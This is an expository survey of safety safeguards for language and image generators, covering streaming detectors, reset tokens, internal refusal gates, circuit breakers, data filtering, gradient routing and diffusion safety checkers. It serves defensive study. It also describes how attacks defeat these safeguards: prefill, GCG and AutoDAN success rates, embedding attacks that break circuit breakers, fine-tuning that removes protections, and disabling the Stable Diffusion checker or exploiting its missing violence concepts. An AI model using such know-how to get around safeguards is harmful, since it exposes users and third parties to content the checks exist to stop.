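Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, train their detector, StreamGuard, to forecast harm instead of locating it. For a partial answer $y_{\le t}$ to prompt $x$, four language models write four continuations each, and a guard scores the 16 completed answers. The training target is the average score:

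$$\hat v_t=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{m=1}^{16}O\big(x,\;y_{\le t}+\tilde y^{(m)}\big)$$

Here $\tilde y^{(m)}$ is the $m$-th continuation and $O$ is the guard's score between 0 and 1. If 12 of the continuations score 1 and the rest 0, the target is 0.75. The words "To build a bomb, first you must" contain no instructions yet, but they get a high target because most continuations would contain them. A forecasting detector can therefore stop an answer before any harmful text appears. It may also stop an answer that was about to turn into a refusal, especially if the protected generator is more cautious than the models that wrote the continuations.

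### What the early verdict costs in accuracy

Qwen3Guard's streaming version scores slightly lower than its ordinary one. On English answers, the 8-billion-parameter model's average F1 score falls from 83.9 percent in the ordinary version to 81.1 percent in the streaming version. The smaller models lose 1.9 and 2.8 points.

The loss is much larger if developers train a detector on complete answers and then run it on partial ones. Li and colleagues compared such a detector with their own monitor, which they trained on both token labels and answer labels. The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers, in percent.

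| Parameters | Trained on full answers, checks full answers | Trained on full answers, checks partial answers | Streaming Content Monitor, checks partial answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 95.74 | 88.77 | 95.64 |
| 1.5 billion | 98.19 | 87.79 | 97.91 |
| 7 billion | 92.75 | 78.60 | 97.45 |

At the two smaller sizes, the monitor nearly matches full-text checking, and on average it needs only the first 18 percent of an answer. The monitor does better than full-text checking at 7 billion parameters, but that result is less meaningful because the full-text detector of that size did worse than much smaller ones.

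Li and colleagues attribute the drop in the middle column to the mismatch between complete training texts and partial test texts. Their data suggests a more specific reason, which is that the 7-billion-parameter detector may have been judging little more than the prompt. Nearly 99 percent of the harmful answers in the dataset respond to harmful prompts, compared with 37 percent of the harmless answers. A detector that ignored the answer and flagged every harmful prompt would therefore catch 98.8 percent of harmful answers and pass 62.5 percent of harmless ones. The 7-billion-parameter detector caught 98.4 percent and passed 63.2 percent.

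To test for this shortcut, Lenin and colleagues wrote 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. The first version of their guard flagged the harmful answer alone in only 13.9 percent of the pairs. In the rest, it flagged both answers or neither. On the harmful answers, its first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harm began. Only 2.2 percent of the harmful answers in its training data had opened with safe text, so training did little to make the guard rely on the answer.

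The researchers then trained a copy of the guard on 106,043 new answers, half of them harmful, with many matched pairs and late turns. The released model averages the weights of the copy and the original. Its F1 score on six benchmarks was 83.6 percent, up from 72.8 percent for the original and about the same as the best guards that check full answers. It still flagged 14.3 percent of the harmless answers and missed 19.5 percent of the harmful ones. The improvement may be partly specific to these benchmarks, because the researchers used the guard's errors on them to design the new training data.

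Averaging the weights also made the guard worse at detecting answers that turn harmful midway. In an earlier round of training, the averaged model caught 47.6 percent of these answers, while the retrained copy alone caught 72.6 percent. But the averaged model had the higher benchmark score, 81.0 percent compared with 76.3 percent, so an operator who chose the guard by its benchmark score would pick the one that misses more of these answers.

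The best-known test of timing provides little evidence about such cases. The Qwen Team had people mark the first harmful sentence in 813 answers. In nearly 86 percent of them, the first flag from the team's streaming guard fell within that sentence. Kavumba and colleagues later used the same answers to compare StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard, both with 8 billion parameters. They counted a flag as on time if it came before the end of the marked sentence.

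| | StreamGuard | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 92.6% | 89.9% |
| Late | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Never flagged | 4.9% | 7.9% |
| Harmless answers flagged (separate test) | 4.5% | 4.6% |

In 91 percent of these answers, the marked sentence is the first one, so a guard that judged only the prompt could do well here. The test also does not penalize flagging too early, because all 813 answers are harmful. The separate test of harmless answers shows no sign that forecasting causes more false alarms at this size, but the 3-billion-parameter StreamGuard flagged 6.0 percent of the harmless answers, compared with 4.9 percent for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard.

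Detection takes longer when a reasoning model writes out its thinking first. In a second set of 569 such texts, Qwen3Guard detected the harm within 128 tokens in about two-thirds of cases.

### What the system can do after a flag

The simplest response is to stop the answer when the detector flags harm. The user will already have received any harmful text that came before the flag, so Lenin and colleagues advise holding back a short buffer for the most serious kinds of harm. At 50 tokens per second, a 40-token buffer would delay the text by 0.8 seconds and hide any harm that the detector flags within 40 tokens of its start.

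False alarms also do the most damage when the response is to stop the answer. A nurse who asks about overdose thresholds loses the rest of a legitimate answer, possibly mid-sentence. Stopping can even make the answer more dangerous if it cuts off a warning that would have followed the dose. Li and colleagues suggest setting $k$ by audience, with a low value for a children's product and a higher one for customer service, where false alarms annoy users more than a few extra words would harm them.

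The operator can also withdraw text already shown. This limits how long it stays on the screen, but a user may have read or copied it by then.

Another option is to **pass the request to another model** or have the same one start again. Li and colleagues mention both but don't test them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has a filter that sends some requests to a weaker model, so after a false alarm the user still gets an answer, but a worse one. For less urgent harms, the system can let the answer finish and send it to a human reviewer.

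The system can instead **go back and redirect the generator**. The Qwen Team combined its streaming guard with CARE, a method that removes the flagged passage and prompts the generator to reflect on the problem before it continues. The team used Qwen3-4B, a small open-weights model, as the generator, with a buffer of 40 tokens and up to five attempts.

| | Safe answers, judged by a large Qwen model | Safe answers, judged by WildGuard | Quality score | Average extra wait |
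|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without thinking, generator alone | 47.5% | 64.7% | 50.0 | none |
| Without thinking, with CARE | 85.7% | 95.7% | 66.4 | 70 tokens |
| With thinking, generator alone | 43.8% | 59.0% | 58.1 | none |
| With thinking, with CARE | 72.0% | 88.9% | 67.8 | 101 tokens |

The two judges' estimates of how many answers remain harmful after CARE differ by 10 to 17 points, but both show a large improvement. At 50 tokens per second, the extra wait is 1.4 to 2 seconds. A false alarm causes a similar pause and perhaps a slightly different answer, so an operator can tolerate a lower threshold with CARE than with a system that stops at the first flag.

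### Letting the generator discard its own text

The generator can also learn to retract its own output, without a separate detector. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) added a reset token to the vocabulary. When the generator produces this token, the software discards everything before it and keeps only what follows.

Training had two stages. In the first, the model saw a prompt with the beginning of a harmful answer and learned to continue with the reset token and a safe answer. The training did not reward the model for writing the harmful beginning. In the second stage, the model learned which of two answers to prefer. A harmful beginning followed by a reset and a safe answer ranked above the complete harmful answer, and an uninterrupted safe answer ranked above one that reset into a harmful answer. After the first stage alone, Llama-3-8B reset on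 only 0.2 percent of the 1,033 harmful test prompts, compared with 49.9 percent after both stages.

Adding resets to the training reduced harmful answers from 5.2 to 1.5 percent for Llama-3-8B and from 10.8 to 6.1 percent for the smaller Gemma-2-2B. (The paper's abstract gives 6.1 percent as Llama's starting rate, which doesn't match its table.) When an attacker randomly sampled ten answers to each prompt from Llama, at least one was harmful for 16 percent of the prompts, down from 66 percent.

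The method also helped against attacks, although the training had included none. These are the success rates on Llama:

| Attack | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the opening of a harmful answer | 85.0% | 2.6% |
| GCG, an automatically optimized string added to the prompt | 62.5% | 16.5% |
| GCG adapted to suppress the reset token | 73.0% | 21.0% |
| AutoDAN, automatically rewritten jailbreaks | 84.0% | 37.0% |

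Resets work best against the first attack, which exploits shallow safety alignment, because they let the model refuse after a harmful opening. AutoDAN succeeded more often than the attack designed to defeat resets, so a better adaptive attack could probably succeed more often. Zhang and colleagues say that none of their models is robust enough.

The model also reset far more often than it needed to. It reset on about half of the harmful prompts, although the version without resets gave harmful answers to only about one in 20. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some resets discard safe text. On the harmful prompts, users waited an extra second on average for the first token that wasn't later discarded, and the system produced 12 percent fewer usable tokens per second. Making the reset token slightly less likely removed most of this slowdown with little loss of safety. On ordinary tasks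 the models almost never reset.

The reset token does not solve the timing problem by itself. A product that shows text immediately will have shown the harmful beginning before the model discards it, and developers who hold text back can't know how long to wait for a possible reset.

A full reset also wastes harmless text in long answers. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) proposes BSAFE, which lets the model return to any earlier point and replace only the faulty passage. If the model reset the pesticide answer at token 210, it would lose 199 harmless tokens, whereas BSAFE could keep them and replace about ten. The developer can also adjust how readily the model backtracks for each safety policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) criticizes BSAFE for still having to rewrite the faulty passage. In its method, the model outputs one token for the kind of violation and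 another for how far to go back.

These methods all require the developer to retrain the generator, so an operator who uses someone else's model through an interface can't add them.

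## Putting the safeguard into the weights

Anyone who runs an open-weights model can leave out the separate detectors, so only the safeguards that the developer builds into the weights come with every copy. Refusal training is one such safeguard, but further training can remove the refusals. Nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

Researchers have tried four ways to build sturdier safeguards into a model's weights. Internal gates switch the model's behavior based on its internal state. Circuit breakers disrupt the activations that lead to harmful answers. Data filtering keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model, and gradient routing confines it to parameters that the developer can delete. Only internal gates detect anything while the model is running. The other three need a detector, or at least labeled examples, during training, and the models they produce don't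 output a harm score.

### Gates inside the model

An internal gate is a probe connected to a switch. Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, added one, called SafeSwitch, to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A harmful answer requires both a harmful request and a model that goes along with it, so they trained one probe to predict each and multiplied the results:

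$$p_{\text{unsafe}}=p_{\text{harmful request}}\times p_{\text{compliance}}$$

If the first probe gives a request 0.9 and the second gives it 0.3, the product is 0.27 and the gate stays closed, because the model is probably about to refuse anyway. If the second probe gives 0.8 instead, the product is 0.72 and the gate opens.

The compliance probe improves once the model has written a few tokens, but the request probe gets worse because the answer's tokens only add noise to a judgment about the prompt. The researchers therefore run the request probe at the end of the prompt and the compliance probe three tokens into the answer. On Llama-3.1-8B, the pair reached an F1 score of over 90 percent. Even when both probes used the prompt alone, they scored at least 4 points higher than a single probe that predicted the outcome directly.

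The switch acts on the model's output layer, a matrix $T$ that turns the last activation $h$ into one logit for each token in the vocabulary. Training on refusals that GPT-4 wrote produced a second matrix $T_R$, the refusal head, which raises the logits of words that begin and explain a refusal:

$$z=(T+g\,T_R)\,h,\qquad g=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p_{\text{unsafe}}>0.5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

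With the refusal head always on, Llama answered only 2.3 percent of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, but its score on harmless requests that look harmful fell from 73.5 to 36.5 percent. The gate recovers most of that loss. Each cell below gives the figure without SafeSwitch, then with it. A higher score in the last column means fewer wrongful refusals.

| Model | Harmful requests answered, SORRY-Bench | Harmful requests answered, TrustLLM | Score on harmless look-alikes |
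|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% / 6.6% | 19.2% / 7.6% | 73.5% / 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.6% / 11.1% | 28.1% / 9.0% | 70.5% / 61.5% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 71.8% / 9.0% | 36.8% / 9.5% | 74.0% / 54.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 80.9% / 7.6% | 37.1% / 12.6% | 79.0% / 55.5% |

According to its abstract, SafeSwitch cuts harmful outputs by over 80 percent. The reductions are 85 to 91 percent on SORRY-Bench but only 61 to 74 percent on TrustLLM. The researchers also trained the refusal head on requests from these two benchmarks. When they trained Llama's head on TrustLLM alone, the model answered 29.6 percent of the SORRY-Bench requests. Much of the benefit therefore depends on training on similar requests.

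The refusals became more useful. The share that gave a reason or a constructive suggestion rose from 33 to 70 percent for Llama and from 33 to 80 percent for Yi.

The probes' mistakes resemble those of other detectors. They missed harmful requests on topics they didn't treat as sensitive, such as financial advice, and harmful requests mixed in with harmless ones. They raised false alarms over historical events and war games. Because they predicted harm three tokens into the answer, they would also miss an answer that turned harmful at token 200, unless its opening already showed signs of harm.

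A more basic weakness of the gate is that a user with open weights can remove it as easily as an external filter. The probes and the refusal head are small additions to the original model, which remains intact, and the formula gives exactly that model when $g$ is 0. A gate like this is therefore most useful to a company that runs the model on its own servers.

### Circuit breakers

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) changed the model so that a harmful answer becomes incoherent while the model is producing it. They kept one copy of the model frozen as a reference and added low-rank adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights, to a second copy.

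The training data also had two parts. One contained harmful answers, and the other contained ordinary conversations that the model should process as before. For models that already refused well, the researchers deleted the harmful requests and kept only the answers, because otherwise the activations might have reflected the model's tendency to refuse instead of the process that produces harmful text.

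On harmful answers, training reduces the *rerouting loss*. If $h$ is an activation in the frozen copy and $h'$ the corresponding activation in the trained copy, this loss is

$$L_{\text{reroute}}=\max\left(0,\ \frac{h\cdot h'}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert h'\rVert}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. For example, if $h$ is (3, 4) and $h'$ is (4, 3), the loss is 0.96. If training turns $h'$ to (4, −3), the loss drops to 0. Because of the maximum in the formula, turning $h'$ further does not reduce the loss. The later layers then receive a vector unrelated to the one they need to continue the answer.

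If training used only this loss, it could wreck the model's other abilities too. On the ordinary conversations it therefore reduces the *retention loss*, the distance between the two activations:

$$L_{\text{retain}}=\lVert h-h'\rVert$$

The total loss shifts its emphasis over the $T$ training steps:

$$L=\alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right)L_{\text{reroute}}+\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_{\text{retain}}$$

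Here $t$ is the current step and $\alpha$ is a constant. At the start only the rerouting loss counts, and by the end both losses count equally.

Refusal training is shallow because it depends on the first few words of an answer. Circuit breakers address this weakness by acting on the activations throughout a harmful answer. On Llama-3-8B, they reduced the success rate of attacks that supply the opening of a harmful answer from 84.9 to 3.3 percent. The researchers also compared circuit breakers with a probe that stops the answer as soon as it flags a token. They set the probe's threshold so that both methods refused about the same share of WildChat requests. The table gives attack success rates in percent, except in the last row.

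| | Llama-3, original | With probe | With circuit breakers | Mistral, original | With probe | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 12.4 | 5.8 | 1.2 | 57.8 | 12.5 | 4.9 |
| Automatically optimized string (GCG) | 44.5 | 9.1 | 2.5 | 88.7 | 14.6 | 11.2 |
| Attack on the input vectors | 80.4 | 12.2 | 9.6 | 92.1 | 13.0 | 15.7 |
| Average of five settings | 32.6 | 6.8 | 3.1 | 80.6 | 14.3 | 11.2 |
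| WildChat requests refused | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 3.4 |

Circuit breakers did better than the probe on average, even though the probe had an easier test because the attackers weren't trying to evade it. Zou and colleagues report almost no loss of ability, and Llama's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell only from 8.05 to 8.00. But Llama refused nearly three times as many WildChat requests as before, which users would probably notice more than the drop in score.

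The protection was weaker against kinds of harm unrelated to those in the training data. The researchers tested only single questions, not longer conversations. They also found that the activations change measurably when a circuit breaker takes effect, so an operator could add a probe that detects the change and replaces the broken text with a proper refusal.

Later tests were less favorable. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reports a 100 percent success rate for a modified attack on the input vectors, the numbers into which a model converts the words of a prompt. Zou and colleagues had called this kind of attack unrealistically strong. That is fair for a hosted chatbot, whose users can only type text, but anyone who runs open weights has access to the vectors.

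Further training is an even more serious problem. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used circuit breakers to suppress knowledge of dangerous biology in a model of their own. The protection quickly wore off when they trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles unrelated to the suppressed topic. The circuit breakers had only blocked access to the knowledge, which was still in the weights. A hospital that trained such a model on its own documents might therefore remove the safeguard without knowing it.

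### Leaving the knowledge out

Data filtering avoids this problem because the model never learns the material. The harm detector then runs once, before training, so its speed matters much less than in a live product.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to lack "biothreat proxy knowledge", their term for facts about viruses and laboratory methods that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. Their filter has two stages. The first flags any training document that contains at least two key terms from a list that a large language model drew up from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. In the second, a small classifier judges the content of each flagged document and decides whether to discard it.

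More than 90 percent of the documents contained too few of the terms to need further review. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors and used less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training.

Neither filtered model used the full cascade throughout training. One relied on the list of terms alone, which removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main part of the training data. The other used the classifier only in the final phase of training, which covered 50 billion tokens. The researchers preferred to remove too much, and many of the discarded documents were harmless. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) puts the filter's precision at 44 percent and its recall at 98 percent, so more than half of what it flagged was not the targeted content.

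Testing whether a model lacks particular knowledge is difficult. The standard benchmark, WMDP-Bio, has four answers to each question, but always choosing the longest one gives a score of 46 percent. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer without seeing the question itself. In a second version of the test, the model had to rate each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, but they did better than chance on the multiple-choice version, where circuit breakers suppressed the knowledge more effectively. The researchers saw no loss in general knowledge outside biology.

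When the researchers tried to train the knowledge back into the filtered models, the models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens of text about the subject, while earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Training on Wikipedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back at all.

A filtered model can still use harmful information that someone supplies. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when they had the summary. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model made it much worse at using the summary, so the two methods complement each other. But when the researchers both trained the models further and supplied the summaries, every defense failed, including filtering combined with circuit breakers.

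How much this matters depends on where the information comes from. If it is on the open web, a person could find and read it without the model, so O'Brien and colleagues expect the model to add little. That argument is weaker for someone who has the papers but can't understand them. On a hosted system, the same property can be useful, because the company can give vetted researchers a database of sensitive papers and keep it from everyone else.

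The team also tried to strengthen the models' ignorance with misinformation. They used a language model to rewrite the dangerous papers with false content, then added the results to the training data. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. The team suspects that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biological terms to guess better.

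### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole text. If a biography of a chemist has one paragraph on nerve agents, the developer loses either the biography or the protection. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed only the relevant tokens. They modified the usual training loss with a factor $m_i$, which is 0 for tokens that a classifier has flagged and 1 for all others:

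$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}m_i\log p_\theta(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The model is then not trained to predict flagged tokens. They still appear in its input when it predicts later tokens, however, so it might learn something from them. In a stricter version, the researchers also replaced each flagged token with a placeholder.

The models were too small to have any dangerous abilities, so the researchers instead tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping closely related knowledge of biology. When both methods reduced medical knowledge to the same level, token filtering damaged knowledge of biology less than document filtering did.

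The effect grew as model size increased from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

Rathi and Radford found that token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones. This bears on an old objection, that a model has to know about a danger to refuse requests about it. Earlier studies had found the reverse for toxicity, where models trained on less toxic text were harder to train to respond properly to toxic requests.

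The difference probably lies in the kind of harm. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works against precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small part of its training data. A model doesn't need such knowledge to produce insults or agree to a harmful request. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that these models did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered ones.

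### Knowledge in removable parts

Filtering depends on finding the harmful documents, and any detector misses some. *Gradient routing* reduces this dependence by controlling which parameters learn from which data. The developer lets the model learn the dangerous material, but steers that learning into a reserved part of the network and deletes the part after training.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for controlling which parameters a training example changes. The gradient gives the direction and size of the change that the example would make to each parameter. Gradient routing multiplies parts of the gradient by a mask, usually 0 or 1, that depends on the example. Where the mask is 0, the example leaves the parameters unchanged.

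One of their experiments shows why this can work with incomplete labels. They trained a 303-million-parameter language model and, wherever the next word was "California", let the example affect only one number in the activation vectors of certain layers. After training, that number was also linked to "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had never routed those words. They call this effect *absorption*, where once a part of the network specializes in a topic, related examples tend to train the same part, even without labels.

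Shilov and colleagues developed a variant called selective gradient masking. It divides the parameters into a removable and a permanent group and treats the training data in three ways:

| Training data | Parameters used to process it | Parameters it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as the unwanted topic | all | removable only |
| Labeled as harmless | permanent only | permanent only |
| Unlabeled or uncertain | all | all |

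The second row prepares the permanent group to work alone. After training, the developer sets all the removable parameters to zero.

The researchers measured how much knowledge still ends up in the permanent group by training small models on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. In one test, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label. After the deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1 percent of the unlabeled amount. With data filtering, all 144 million tokens would have had their full effect. The leakage was smaller in larger models, but the largest had only 64 million parameters.

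A more realistic test used a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted topic. The removable group consisted of one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units in each layer. Articles on medicine often contain some biology, so a weak filter that removed only the biology articles left this knowledge in the training data. A strict filter that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment discarded a lot of harmless material. The model trained with selective gradient masking learned more about these neighboring subjects than the one trained with the strict filter, and less biology than the models trained with either filter.

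The researchers then retrained each model on biology until it matched a model that had never lost the knowledge. This took 13 million tokens of biology for RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model, 85 million for the weak filter, and 92 million for both the strict filter and selective gradient masking. Masking is therefore about as durable as filtering. It slightly reduces general performance, by an amount equivalent to losing 5 or 6 percent of the training computation.

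### One training run, several models

Deleting the knowledge also takes it away from people who need it, such as vaccine researchers. A developer could train a separate filtered model for each group of users, but each one would need its own training run. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend gradient routing so that a single run is enough. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every MLP block in the network. The layer's output is the sum of the active parts:

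$$h_{\text{out}}=E_1(h_{\text{in}})+\sum_{i=2}^{N}m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

$E_1$ is the core, which is always active, and $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules. The operator sets $m_i$ to 1 for subjects that a user may access and to 0 for the rest. For example, a virology laboratory would get the virology module, and a security company would get the cybersecurity module.

A text on virology always trains the virology module. In the main experiment, it also trained the core half the time, because the module works better if the core has learned some of the basics. The developer can lower this share to separate the two more strictly, but the module then performs somewhat worse. During some training steps on general text, the software also switches on a random module, so that the core learns to work with or without one.

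In a test on children's stories, Roland and colleagues scored each model by the share of an ordinary training run needed to reach the same loss. On story topics whose modules were on, GRAM averaged 95 percent, compared with 96 percent for separately filtered models. On one topic whose module was off, GRAM scored 61 percent and the filtered models 65 percent. The last two scores are far from zero because stories on different topics share most of their language.

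The researchers then tested GRAM on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. They report that GRAM closely matched filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and that the gap on removed subjects widened as models got larger. One training run replaced five, so training took a fifth of the compute.

The claim that GRAM resists further training about as well as filtering is based on a mild test. The GRAM researchers used about half a million tokens per subject, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used. The GRAM researchers call this a limited adversary and expect partial recovery with more data, even from filtered models.

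GRAM suits hosted models best, because the developer controls which modules are switched on. For an open release, the developer would have to delete the sensitive modules from the published file, since anyone could turn a disabled module back on.

### Whether open models can be safeguarded at all

Filtering gives some reason for optimism because an attacker can't simply switch it off. They have to put the missing knowledge back, which takes suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, even though they contain only harmless proxies. A collection of truly dangerous texts would probably be harder to assemble, since it requires the expertise that the attacker hopes to get from the model. In the two studies from 2026, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models also grows with model size, which is encouraging for developers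 of larger models.

The same researchers also give reasons for doubt. Ten thousand training steps are not many in absolute terms. Their own attempts took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and someone who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands. They say nobody yet knows how the effort of collecting dangerous data relates to the damage the data can do. The risk depends partly on the resources and aims of outsiders, which no developer controls, so they also recommend monitoring how people use open models.

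The evidence on scale is less clear than the growing gap suggests. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning, the deliberate planting of manipulated texts in training data. It found that the number of such texts needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. If the same held for ordinary documents that a filter misses, larger models would need ever more accurate filters. Rathi and Radford found that a poor classifier can still work if the developer lowers its threshold, which removes more harmless text, and gives the model enough training. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, and the largest in the GRAM study had 5 billion. Neither study tested a frontier model, and both used proxies for the most dangerous knowledge.

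How well a safeguard in the weights protects an open model depends on the harm. For harms that require rare and precise knowledge, such as biological weapons, filtering the training data or using gradient routing can make the model considerably less useful to an attacker, at least until the attacker finds the missing information elsewhere. Harassment and similar harms require only common knowledge and a model willing to comply. Developers can leave out little of that knowledge, so they have to rely on refusals or circuit breakers, and further training can undo both.

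## Safeguards in image and video generators

Like developers of text generators, developers of image generators can put detectors around the generator or change how it produces pictures. But their detectors need to check pictures as well as prompts, because a picture can be harmful even if every word of the prompt is innocent, and many products let users upload photographs of real people. The timing is easier than with text, because the product can hold the picture back until a detector has checked it.

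### One request, five places to check

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a coworker at her desk and asks for the same woman "dressed for bed". A text classifier that checks the prompt first may well let it pass, because the prompt contains no explicit words and the same wording would be harmless in a request about a cartoon bear.

A separate image classifier can check the uploaded photograph for known abuse material or estimate whether it shows a child. An ordinary office photograph passes this check too.

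A prompt and an uploaded image can be harmful together, as when a user requests a sexualized edit of a photo of a real person who hasn't agreed to it. Users of xAI's chatbot Grok made this kind of edit notorious. OpenAI's listed safeguards for ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026, include analyzing prompts and uploaded images together to find malicious edits, much as an exchange classifier analyzes a prompt and the model's response together.

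The third place is the text embedding, the vectors that the generator's text encoder computes from the prompt. In *Latent Guard* (2024), Liu and colleagues train a small network on top of the text encoder to detect blacklisted concepts in a prompt. Prompts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so this can catch wordings that a list of forbidden words would miss. The operator can also change the blacklist without retraining. But the embedding contains only what the text encoder extracts from the prompt, and the text in this example contains very little information.

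During generation, a detector can use the intermediate latent, the compressed and still noisy picture. Rearranging the formula for adding noise gives an estimate of the clean latent at any step:

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

As before, $x_t$ is the noisy latent, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the estimated noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 1 when little noise remains. The decoder can turn $\hat x_0$ into a preview, which is blurry at first and sharper later. If a detector recognized the woman's nightwear after 20 of 50 denoising steps, the system could skip the other 30. Stopping early would save computation but wouldn't protect the user any better than a check at the end, because most products don't show the unfinished picture.

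The last of the five checks examines the finished picture. It has the most evidence to work with and is the only one that can find every kind of visible harm, including harm the generator added on its own. However, it runs only after the system has done all the computation to generate the picture.

### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

Stable Diffusion's first public release, in August 2022, included a check of this last kind. The check's code is published in Hugging Face's Diffusers library and is short enough to read line by line.

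The checker contains an image encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to give pictures and their captions similar vectors. The encoder turns the finished picture into a vector $v$ of 768 numbers. The checker also stores 17 concept vectors $c_1,\dots,c_{17}$, each with its own threshold $\tau_i$. It computes the cosine similarity between the picture and each concept, and flags the picture if any similarity exceeds its threshold:

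$$\frac{v\cdot c_i}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert c_i\rVert}+a>\tau_i\quad\text{for at least one } i$$

The adjustment $a$ is normally 0. It becomes 0.01 if the picture is similar enough to any of three further vectors, the "special care" concepts, which makes the checker slightly stricter about the other 17. A match with a special-care concept doesn't block a picture by itself.

If the vectors had three numbers instead of 768, a picture might have the vector (2, 1, 2), which has length 3, and a concept the vector (6, −2, −3), which has length 7. The dot product is 12 − 2 − 6 = 4, so the similarity is 4/21, or about 0.190. If the concept's threshold is 0.195, the picture passes. If the picture also resembles a special-care concept, its score rises to 0.200 and the checker flags it. The software then replaces every pixel with black and suggests trying another prompt or random starting point.

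The developers published the concept vectors without the words behind them. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) identified likely words by comparing the vectors with the CLIP embeddings of a large vocabulary. All 17 concepts concerned sexual content, and the special-care concepts concerned young children. No vector represented violence or gore, so a photorealistic picture of a beheading would pass the filter unless it resembled a sexual concept.

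The checker can also be removed. It has its own weights, the denoising network doesn't depend on it, and anyone who loads the model with Diffusers can set the checker to "None" and get every image unfiltered. Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested their five generators with the external filters off and needed no special technique to do so.

### Steering each denoising step

*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023) instead changes the picture while the generator is making it. It builds on classifier-free guidance, a standard technique for making a picture follow its prompt more closely. At each step the network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt ($\epsilon_p$) and once with an empty prompt ($\epsilon_\varnothing$). The software then exaggerates the difference by a factor $s_g$:

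$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\varnothing+s_g\,(\epsilon_p-\epsilon_\varnothing)$$

Safe latent diffusion adds a third estimate, $\epsilon_S$, for a text that lists unwanted content such as violence, nudity and cruelty. It subtracts the direction in which this text would push the picture:

$$\bar\epsilon=\epsilon_\varnothing+s_g\big(\epsilon_p-\epsilon_\varnothing-\mu\,(\epsilon_S-\epsilon_\varnothing)\big)$$

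The weight $\mu$ differs for each number in the latent. In the published code, it is

$$\mu=\begin{cases}\min\big(1,\;s_S\,|\epsilon_p-\epsilon_S|\big) & \text{if } \epsilon_p-\epsilon_S<\lambda\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

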